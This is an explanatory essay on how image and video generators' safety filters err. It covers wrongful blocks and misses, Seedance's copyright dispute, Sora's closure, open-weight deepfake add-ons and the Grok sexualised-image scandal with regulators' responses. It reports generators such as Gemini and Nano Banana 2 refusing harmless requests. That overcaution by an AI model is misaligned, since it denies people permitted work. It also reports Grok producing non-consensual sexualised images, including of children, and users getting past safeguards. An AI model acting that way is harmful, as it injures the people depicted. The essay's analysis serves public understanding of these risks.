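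Newer generators still make both errors. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested systems that edit an existing picture. Google's Gemini refused 87.1% of edits with an unsafe purpose, but also 14.0% of harmless edits to safe pictures on risky-looking themes. For OpenAI's GPT, the figures were 81.6% and 11.5%. Both systems seemed to react mainly to the words of the request. When the picture itself showed violence or hate and the user asked for something neutral, such as better image quality, they refused less than a quarter of the time. The test counts those permitted edits as failures, though a news photographer with a dark picture from a war would want such an edit allowed.

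*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of requests. Some of the prompts contained stereotypes that a developer might reasonably want to refuse, but Nano Banana 2 also refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including "Bangladesh's social environment toward women."

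GPT Image 2 still wrongly blocks some requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that the model refused to draw a map for a harmless game about escaping from a mental hospital.

Wrongful blocks can also be much more common for some countries than for others. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that the older DALL-E 3 refused up to 72% of political prompts for Chinese contexts and under 17% for English-speaking ones, while Imagen 3 made pictures for all of them.

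Other tests find mostly misses. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for pictures that can do harm without looking overtly harmful. The generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests, and GPT Image 2, which refused the most, refused 5.38%.

### What developers publish

Developers know much more about their filters than outside testers do, but they seldom publish both error rates. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is an exception. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to break the rules, made videos with a version of the model that had no training to refuse, and ran the results through its filters. Converted into errors, the figures are:

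| Category | Miss rate | Wrongful-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

OpenAI's filters missed almost no self-harm but blocked one in 19 harmless videos in that category. They allowed more misses for violence, which is roughly what the director would want. Both error rates were lower for videos showing a real person's likeness, which is encouraging because a miss there hurts somebody most directly.

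Even so, errors of this size would be very noticeable in everyday use. With the violence figures and the invented base rate of 0.5%, about 86% of blocks would be mistaken. But the harmless videos in OpenAI's test came from prompts meant to cause trouble, so ordinary requests would probably set off the filters less often.

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 give miss rates but no wrongful-block rate. A developer could get an excellent result on such a test by blocking everything. OpenAI's headline miss rate of 1.09% for Images 2.5 is a share of all the test prompts, most of which produced a safe picture that the filters had no reason to block. Among the outputs that OpenAI counted as unsafe, whether blocked or shown, about 4.7% got through.

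The measured error rate also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI put the share of forbidden pictures shown by Images 2.0 at 0.9% in its April 2026 test and at 1.64% in its September test. Comparing figures from different developers would be even less reliable.

Google DeepMind gives neither error rate in its model cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini Omni Flash, although the Omni Flash card lists failures during harmless use as one of its two main safety concerns. The Flash Image card refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which reports a change of −10.4% in "unjustified refusals" compared with an older model. Without the older model's rate, users can't work out how often the new one refuses requests without good reason, and the figure is for the underlying language model, not for image generation.

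### Whether better filters can reduce both errors

Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a more accurate filter can reduce both. Some of the gains in accuracy come from writing better rules. In the *FVH-Bench* comparison of detectors, the language model GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 when it worked from a general safety policy and 90.8 with a method that breaks the judgement into separate conditions.

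Changing the generator can help too. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes a method that cut the share of unsafe pictures to 2.36%, against 6.22% for PromptGuard, a rival method. On harmless prompts, the pictures matched the words almost as well as those of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which shows that making a generator safer need not make it much worse at following prompts. However, the model is old, and the comparison did not measure wrongful blocks.

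In a more current example, the stronger of ChatGPT Images 2.5's two models produced safe pictures 1.8 percentage points more often than its predecessor on the same hard prompts. It also needed blocking 1.2 points less often and showed no more forbidden pictures. So a user whose prompt sounded bad was slightly more likely to get a picture.

Making a filter more accurate can't supply facts that are missing from the request, such as whether the person in a photograph has consented. Imagine 1,000 requests to show the woman in a photograph wearing a bikini. In 300 cases she is a model who has agreed to advertise swimwear, and in 700 she is a stranger on a train. If the photographs and wording look alike, the filter has to treat all the requests the same way, so it will either block 300 legitimate requests or allow 700 that harm the woman pictured.

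A developer can sometimes ask people for consent and record their answer instead of guessing. At launch, OpenAI blocked Sora 2 from showing real people unless they had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that people could see and delete any video made with their shared likeness, including other users' drafts. Requiring consent also blocks lawful pictures of people who will never opt in, and OpenAI's launch rules excluded text prompts for videos of public figures, including satire.

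Purpose is harder to record, because a user can lie about it. A realistic picture of a long queue outside a named bank could be the cover of a novel or the start of a false rumour that the bank has run out of money. The user may not have decided yet, and somebody else may later use the cover to start the rumour. OpenAI concedes in the Sora 2 card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers". For such cases it relies partly on watermarks and on data in the file that records where a video came from. These can help people identify a fake only after somebody has made it.

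## Whether more capable generators are harder to control

A weak generator can't make a video that fools anyone, so it is natural to expect that developers will lose control as their generators improve. The argument has five premises:

1. Better generators make convincing material of more kinds.
2. Whether a work is harmful depends on facts outside it, such as whether the person shown has consented.
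3. Falling costs increase the number of works, so misses grow even if the error rate stays the same.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights, its trained parameters, once the developer has released them.
5. Competition rewards the developer with looser rules.

Critics reply that better models are also better at judging context, and that control depends on how much effort a developer chooses to make. Both sides can be partly right, because only the premise about convincing material directly concerns a generator's capability. A developer could build a highly capable video generator, keep it on its own servers, charge a lot for it and strictly police its use.

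### Realism, context and volume

In February 2026 the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. He had made it from a two-line prompt with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* reports that the clip drew 1.7 million views on X. A fight scene this convincing used to require the stars or a skilled effects team, so generators have clearly improved.

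They also take more kinds of input. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31. According to the company's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model makes up to 30 seconds of video at a time and accepts 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. A user can therefore supply a face or a voice without naming the person, so a filter that reads the prompt has less information. More files also create more chances of a wrongful block, as do the extra frames in a longer video.

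However, a work doesn't have to be realistic to do harm. A fake nude can humiliate the woman on the train even if everybody knows it is fake, and people were making such pictures with much weaker models. Better generators should also cause fewer accidents, since a generator that follows the prompt closely is less likely to add forbidden content that nobody asked for.

Whether a clip infringes copyright can depend on context outside the clip, such as a licence. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI's users make videos with hundreds of its characters, including some from *Star Wars*. Two months later it sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over clips with recognisable elements of *Star Wars* and Marvel. Two identical clips of Darth Vader could therefore be licensed on one service and infringing on another, and no model could tell which was which from the clips alone.

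But OpenAI didn't need a model to discover it, because OpenAI knows which contracts it has signed. It is much harder to find out whether a stranger in a photograph has consented. Better models might help with public facts, since some can already search the web while they work on a picture. A search could show that there are no news reports of queues outside banks, but not what the user plans to do with a picture of such a queue. The user's intent matters more when the picture is realistic, because a crude cartoon of the queue wouldn't frighten depositors.

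The effect of volume is a matter of multiplication. If users make N requests, a share h of them are harmful and the filter misses a share m of those, then

number of misses = N × h × m.

ByteDance has put Seedance 2.0 into CapCut, its video editor, which reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. If one in a hundred of them makes one clip a month, that is 7.36 million clips. If 0.5% of those requests are harmful and the filter misses 4% of the harmful ones, 1,472 get through each month. If ten times as many people made clips, ByteDance would have to cut the miss rate to 0.4% to keep the number at 1,472.

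These rates are invented, and h need not stay constant. The harmful share may fall as a generator spreads to people who want birthday videos, but people who want fake nudes can each make more of them when the price drops. Lower prices will therefore probably lead to more misses unless filters improve about as fast as use grows. Filters have improved, but they may not always keep pace.

### Seedance before and after Hollywood's complaints

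Seedance is a fairly good test of the reply, because ByteDance made the generator more capable and restricted it more tightly within six months. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reports that users shared clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants after Seedance 2.0 was released. Disney, Netflix, Paramount Skydance, Sony Pictures and Warner Bros. Discovery then sent cease-and-desist letters.

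The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, then also sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In an earlier statement quoted by Information Age, MPA chairman Charles Rivkin accused ByteDance of launching a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement".

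The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that ByteDance promised stronger safeguards but did not explain what it would change. The company reportedly shelved a global launch planned for mid-March while engineers worked on the safeguards. According to The Decoder, paying users in China complained that the new filters affected even harmless prompts.

At the end of March, ByteDance relaunched Seedance 2.0, adding an invisible watermark to its videos and labelling them under C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. The Next Web (2026) reported that testers could still get past some of the safeguards. The relaunch still supports the claim that control depends on effort, because ByteDance tightened the rules around a model that was already on the market.

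By August, research had found that Seedance 2.5 was "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property, according to Deadline's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*. This version makes longer clips than its predecessor and gives users finer control over editing. The studios' complaints should have got worse if greater capability always made a generator harder to control.

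The strength of this evidence depends on the number and variety of prompts tested. If a generator blocked all 20 prompts in a test, the true miss rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 prompts without a miss, the limit would be about 1%. The tester would also need to try harmless prompts, because a filter that rejected every masked man in black would block many original villains as well as Darth Vader.

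Hollywood's characters are also unusually easy to protect. They have well-known names and faces, their owners can supply reference pictures, and ByteDance can block them without guessing why a user wants them. Studio lawyers will find many of the videos that get past the block. The woman on the train has no lawyers monitoring social media for her, and her face is not on a block list. ByteDance could protect her with a broader rule, such as the block on real people's faces that it applied to Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, but this would also stop users from animating photographs of themselves.

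The sequence also doesn't show that the newer model blocked more because it was more capable. ByteDance was under legal pressure and may have just added stricter filters. The safer conclusion is that Seedance's greater capability did not prevent ByteDance from tightening control. OpenAI's results are better evidence that capability can help. When OpenAI had an image generator reason about a request first, it produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often on the same hard prompts.

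On August 17 ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement to protect film and television properties. It covers AI video and image models across TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, another ByteDance service, but the parties published no specific details, according to *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026). So someone who wants to make a lawful parody of a studio character can't tell from the announcement whether the agreement allows it.

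The premise about competition fits the first weeks of this story well. marsmag's *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook* sums up the approach in its subtitle, "Launch First, Negotiate Later". The Cruise clip was free advertising, and a rival that had blocked it would have attracted less attention at launch. Seedance had many rivals. By early April, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 had reached first place in several categories of independent video rankings.

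After those first weeks, ByteDance missed its planned launch date and lost a lot of goodwill among the studios because of its loose rules. So competing developers seem to benefit from loose rules until somebody powerful objects. Competition gives them much less reason to protect people who can't threaten to sue, which is a problem however good the generator is.

### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI's Sora is a less clear case. OpenAI previewed the video model in February 2024 and released a version ten months later. In September 2025 it launched Sora 2 with a social networking app that let users put lifelike versions of themselves and their friends into videos. The app quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store.

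OpenAI required living people to opt in before users could depict them, but the rule did not protect historical figures. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions", and that the company temporarily blocked his likeness. OpenAI said at the time that depicting historical figures involved strong free-speech interests, but that families should ultimately have control. Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers also appeared in outlandish clips. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on such videos only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

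Users also made videos with copyrighted characters such as Ronald McDonald. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for living people. The Disney agreement, which followed in December, would have allowed many such videos with permission, and Disney pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

The Next Web reports that downloads of the Sora app had fallen by 45% by January. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app and the API, the interface through which other companies used the model. The Disney deal ended as well. A day earlier, OpenAI had said in a post about using Sora safely that it was continuing to strengthen the safeguards.

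People who fear uncontrollable generators can say that OpenAI released a deepfake tool, spent six months trying to stop its misuse and then gave up. Those who fear censorship can say that OpenAI lost its audience after removing the amusing parts of a product that users loved.

OpenAI gave neither reason. It told CBS News that demand for computing power was growing and that the company was focusing. It said the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics. In a second statement, OpenAI said it was "prioritizing the highest-value uses" of its computing power. VentureBeat connected the closure to OpenAI's plan for a single "super app" and to reports that it was refocusing to compete with Anthropic for businesses and software developers.

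This doesn't settle the matter, because a company has reasons to leave embarrassing motives out of a press statement. But independent reporting also points to money. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that Sora seems to have used a massive amount of computing power without the income to justify it, and cites industry sources who said it lagged behind competing models. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, which also makes mistakes and is barred from producing some pictures. That would be a strange choice if the company had concluded that it couldn't control creative AI.

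The record does not show that restrictions drove users away. Sora downloads fell after OpenAI tightened its rules, but by then the novelty had worn off and competitors were releasing strong models. A fall would also be expected after a launch that reached number one, since most curious people have already installed the app. Surveying people who stopped using Sora, or comparing it with a similar app that kept looser rules, would help separate these causes.

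The record does not show that misuse forced the closure either. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, told Field that he wasn't sorry to lose the tool but was angry that things seemed to change for business reasons rather than because of real harm. He also expected the consequences to "reverberate even if the app is gone", because Sora had gotten people used to being unsure whether a video was real.

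Sora is also an exception to the premise about falling costs. Making a video may get cheaper every year and still cost more than users or advertisers will pay, in which case a developer may stop offering the service. Closing the service limits misuse there but also removes everything harmless that people made with it.

### Models that anyone can download

ByteDance and OpenAI could tighten their rules or close a service because they ran the generators on their own servers. A user of an open-weight model has the whole generator on his own computer, so he can delete any separate program that came with it to check finished pictures.

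The developer's choice of training data is harder for users to undo, because the model never learned what was left out. Stability AI removed sexual pictures much more aggressively than before from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model released in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Anyone who preferred an earlier version could keep using it.

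Users can also fill such a gap themselves. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the user leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose that one part of the model is a table of weights W with d rows and d columns. The user trains two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and d columns, and adds their product:

new weights = W + BA

With d = 3,000 and r = 16, the user has to train 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million, about 1% as many. The add-on is small enough to share easily, and it can teach the model one particular face.

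*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the descriptions and other data attached to models on Civitai and Hugging Face, two model-sharing sites. It found almost 35,000 downloadable variants that depicted identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, or roughly 430 times each on average. Ninety-six percent of the variants depicted women, and the people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

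Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Someone could copy an ex-girlfriend with a public Instagram account this way, but would struggle to copy a stranger photographed once on a train.

The count measures supply rather than harm. A download doesn't show that anybody made a sexual picture, and one person may download the same file several times. But many of the descriptions indicated that the variant was for intimate pictures, and a single variant can produce any number of them. The Oxford researchers couldn't count variants that people kept or shared privately, so the real number of variants was probably higher.

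After Civitai's ban, users reposted more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face. This later count covers only the reposted copies, so it can't show whether the total has gone up or down since the Oxford study.

All these variants were built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, which were not the most capable generators when the Oxford study appeared. The problem came more from the release of their weights than from their capability. Capability still matters, because whatever a new open-weight model can do remains available to everyone from then on. If somebody releases the weights of a video generator as good as Seedance 2.5, the MPA will have no single company that can restore the protections.

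Open weights also have benefits. An artist can train a model on her own style, keep private pictures on her own computer and keep working if a company closes its service, which Sora's users could not do. A developer that refuses to release weights denies her these benefits. The premise about recall seems to me the most accurate description of the five, but because of these benefits it doesn't show by itself that nobody should release an image model.

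### Whether strict services push misuse elsewhere

Critics of strict rules often say that blocked users go somewhere less visible. If so, a developer that tightens its filter makes its own service look better without helping anyone. Some users do move, as the reposted Civitai models show. After Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018, members regrouped on MrDeepFakes.

To judge the effect, one needs to know how many people move and what they do afterwards. Suppose that a strict rule stops 1,000 harmful pictures and that the users behind a share d of them go elsewhere, where they make k times as many as before. The rule then prevents

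1,000 × (1 − dk)

pictures. If 30% of the misuse moves and continues at the same rate, the rule still prevents 700. It does more harm than good only if dk is greater than 1, for example if half the misuse moves and then more than doubles.

The five thousand reposted models in the Civitai figures equal about one in seven of the Oxford count. This is a very rough estimate of the share that was publicly reposted, because the two counts cover different periods and sites. The share that users saved could be much larger, since many must have kept copies without reposting them.

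Better evidence comes from online communities unrelated to image generators. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two Reddit communities, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. After the move, the communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. However, the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. If deepfake users behave similarly, strict rules would leave a smaller group whose behaviour is worse on average.

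Moving is in one way easier for users of a generator than for members of a forum. A man with an open-weight model can make fake nudes alone, whereas a forum is dull without other members. He still needs to find the model and learn to use it, and many people who would type a request into a free app won't go to that trouble.

The less visible services are not always well hidden either, since many nudification websites rely on large, ordinary hosting companies that can stop hosting them. People also don't need a hidden service for misuse if a popular one allows it, as Grok did.

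Rules can also push harmless users to unfiltered models. If a commercial generator keeps blocking the horror director's battlefield scene because of its severed limbs, he may install an open-weight model with no filter. The developer then loses a customer, and the director has a generator that would also make a fake nude image of the woman on the train.

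## The Grok image scandal and the regulators' response

In the winter of 2025–26, a man who wanted a sexualised picture of a stranger could ask Grok for one in a public reply on X, instead of using an open-weight model. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Three Asian governments blocked Grok within three weeks of a surge in such requests at the end of December. Most of the slower investigations elsewhere have not finished.

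### Two weeks on X

Grok has made images since August 2024, and reports of users asking it to undress women in photographs go back to May 2025. Requests surged on December 29, shortly after Musk announced that X users could edit any picture posted there with one click. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many came from requests to undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs. According to DW, Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in ten minutes on January 2.

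On January 8 X limited the feature to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make pictures of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X blocked altering photographs in this way worldwide, but blocked generating such pictures only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The separate Grok app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

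With an ordinary nudification app, a man uploads a photograph, gets the result privately and chooses whether to share it. On X, he could reply to a woman's post with a request, and Grok would make the picture and publish it in the same thread, where her friends and colleagues might see it. Other users could also see his request and copy it. Normally, a separate company runs the platform where images are posted and can catch those that the generator's safeguards missed, but here the same company ran both Grok and X.

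Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepFakes, a deepfake site that closed in 2025 and at its peak hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. The totals can't be compared directly, because a video of a sex act is very different from a picture of someone in a bikini. But MrDeepFakes took years to build its collection, and its visitors had to seek out the site.

### How many images there were

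Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could count them. The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group, which campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. To find sexualised images of children, the group used AI and then had people check that the person shown was clearly under 18. It found 101, so its estimate was

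4.6 million × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000.

A count of 101 in a random sample has a standard error of about √101, or 10. The 95% range is therefore roughly 81 to 121 images in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 on X. This range accounts only for sampling error. The true number could be higher, because the AI step may have missed some images of children and the reviewers left out teenagers who could pass for adults. But Fortune reported that an analysis of 20,000 images Grok made between December 25 and January 1 found only 30 of "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000, although the two periods only partly overlap and the categories differ.

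For the larger figure, sampling error hardly matters, but the tool's accuracy does. Its F1 score was 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Depending on which of the two was weaker, the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million.

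The definition of "sexualised" matters even more, because it included any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, even a woman's edit of her own beach photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of nudified images. The 23,000 figure also covers a broader category than illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the sample allows.

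The group is also an opponent of Musk. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a court dismissed the case. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Saturday Rewind* that its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, is under US government sanctions. But Conger and colleagues used their own data and found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Their figure is lower than the group's partly because it is deliberately conservative and covers only women. It supports the general scale of the group's estimate, but not the number for children.

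Nobody has a comparable count for the app and website. The French nonprofit AI Forensics examined 800 items recovered from them and judged that almost 10% realistically depicted very young people in sexual activity. The items were not a random sample, so the percentage is weak evidence about the rest of Grok's output. But some of the worst material was evidently in the part of the service that X's January limits did not cover.

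### Lost control or a choice

A developer has lost control if it tries to stop something and fails. That doesn't describe the first two weeks of the Grok scandal well. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes. So xAI had a working safeguard, and it allowed many of the pictures that caused the outcry. The company also stopped most bikini requests on X soon after it decided to, but didn't change its own app.

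Grok's marketing suggests the same. xAI's video tool had a "spicy" mode, and Vergnolle cites a press release that presented it as an expansion of creative freedom. Musk joked about the bikini pictures as requests for them poured in. On January 6, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited by Vergnolle. This remains a suspicion, and X could have benefited from the extra traffic without having planned it.

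Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report on internal documents for this figure and compares it with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Software does most of the filtering at every developer, so the ratio is less bad than it sounds. But people still have to write the rules, test the filters and notice when a new editing button makes a known problem much bigger, and three people can't do much of that.

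xAI's public position was that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is a reasonable rule for the user, but it leaves out the company's part. A person who uploads a picture has made or found it himself, whereas Grok made these pictures and posted them from its own account. Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Since the 101 images in the sample were sexualised but not necessarily naked, his denial and the estimate could both be true.

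Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She relies partly on accusations in lawsuits that no court has tested, but her conclusion seems right about the launch.

The cause of the later failures is harder to determine. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed Wired magazine's finding that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician were still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. In September, a Canadian child-protection centre reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*). The company had by then publicly said it would stop, so these failures look more like lost control, though they could also come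 from a lack of effort. Published miss rates would help to distinguish the two.

### Three countries block Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. The Philippines lifted its block on January 21, after xAI promised to remove specific tools, and Malaysia followed on January 23, after X added safety measures. Indonesia restored access on February 1.

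The main objection to such a block is that it stops a lot of lawful speech. By the Center for Countering Digital Hate's own figures, about a third of Grok's images on X, or 1.6 million, were not sexualised. Grok also answers questions and writes text. A student in Jakarta who used it to summarise the news lost access for three weeks because other people misused the image tool. The block also didn't fully protect Indonesian women, since users in other countries could still edit their photographs.

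The case for the blocks is that they were short, the student could use another chatbot, and a government has few quick ways to influence a foreign company. They may also have sped up the new safeguards. But many other governments were also pressing X when it announced its worldwide limits on January 14, so the blocks weren't the only reason for the change. An order to switch off the editing of real people's photographs would have addressed the same harm with much less disruption to everyone else, if xAI had obeyed it.

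The censorship objection is much stronger against blocking X itself. British prime minister Keir Starmer said on January 9 that all options were on the table, and Musk replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". A rule against sexualised pictures of women made without their consent is a poor example of censorship, but shutting a network where people argue about politics would silence millions who had never used Grok. Blocking only Grok, however, would miss much of the problem. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that AI-made sexual images on X go far beyond Grok, and that X blocked research into them by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

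### Europe's duty to assess risk

The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to look for "systemic" risks, which arise from a service's design, operation and use. It does not require platforms to guarantee that nothing illegal will ever appear. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the two main duties in a case about TikTok's video feed. Article 34 requires a diligent assessment of the risks, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

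Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, although a one-click tool for altering other people's photographs seems an obvious candidate for assessment. X might argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, which xAI offers in three variants. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way.

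Her study also criticises how the reports covered the protection of minors. The reports dealt mostly with children's access to X and age checks, which do not protect a child whose photograph an adult has posted. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

The Commission hasn't ruled on this argument, but its other recent cases suggest that it would take such an omission seriously. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) describes how the Commission fined the shopping site Temu after finding that its assessment relied on general information about e-commerce instead of the site's own risks. Temu had at least assessed its service, whereas X left Grok out of its assessment. The Commission has also begun to bring chatbots under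 the Act directly. In August it added ChatGPT to the list of services with extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, so OpenAI must include ChatGPT in its assessment.

In early December 2026 the Grok investigation was still open, and the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings. Vergnolle fears that if the EU can't enforce the Act in a case about sexual images of children, it will do worse with disputed material such as disinformation. Her worry about the outcome is reasonable, but ten months is not long for an investigation under this law. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta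 can now examine the file and reply before any final decision. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A procedure like this is too slow for a woman whose picture is circulating, because she needs help within hours.

The Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, weeks before the Grok scandal, and people often confuse the two cases. Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine followed a two-year investigation, and that regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X and Musk are still asking an EU court to annul the December decision, and in September the US government applied to support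 them. The court's ruling would not decide whether X should have assessed Grok.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on January 12. By October it was deciding whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, but narrowed that part of the case after X changed its systems. The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Consent is hard for a filter to judge when that information is missing, but in these tests the users had supplied it.

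Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, finding in June that the deepfakes broke Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, according to *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026).

| Place | Action | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Digital Services Act investigation, opened in January | Undecided in December |
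| United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation, opened in January | Deciding on X's illegal-content duties since October |
| United Kingdom and Ireland | Data-protection investigations, opened in February | No known decision |
| Ireland | Police investigations | 244 by March, about half over child abuse material |
| France | Criminal investigation, with a search of X's Paris offices in February | Musk missed a hearing in April, and prosecutors said they would continue |
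| Canada | Privacy investigation | Violation found in June |
| California | Attorney general's investigation, opened in January | No known decision |

Some of the people pictured have gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised pictures made from her photographs. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). If she is right, the problem began with the training data, and filtering prompts would not have fixed it.

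Clubic reports that SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing. That gives the company a reason to strengthen its safeguards even if every regulator is slow, but also to block harmless requests, since a subscriber whose request is refused is much less likely to win damages than someone harmed by an image.

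### Subscribers who found Grok too strict

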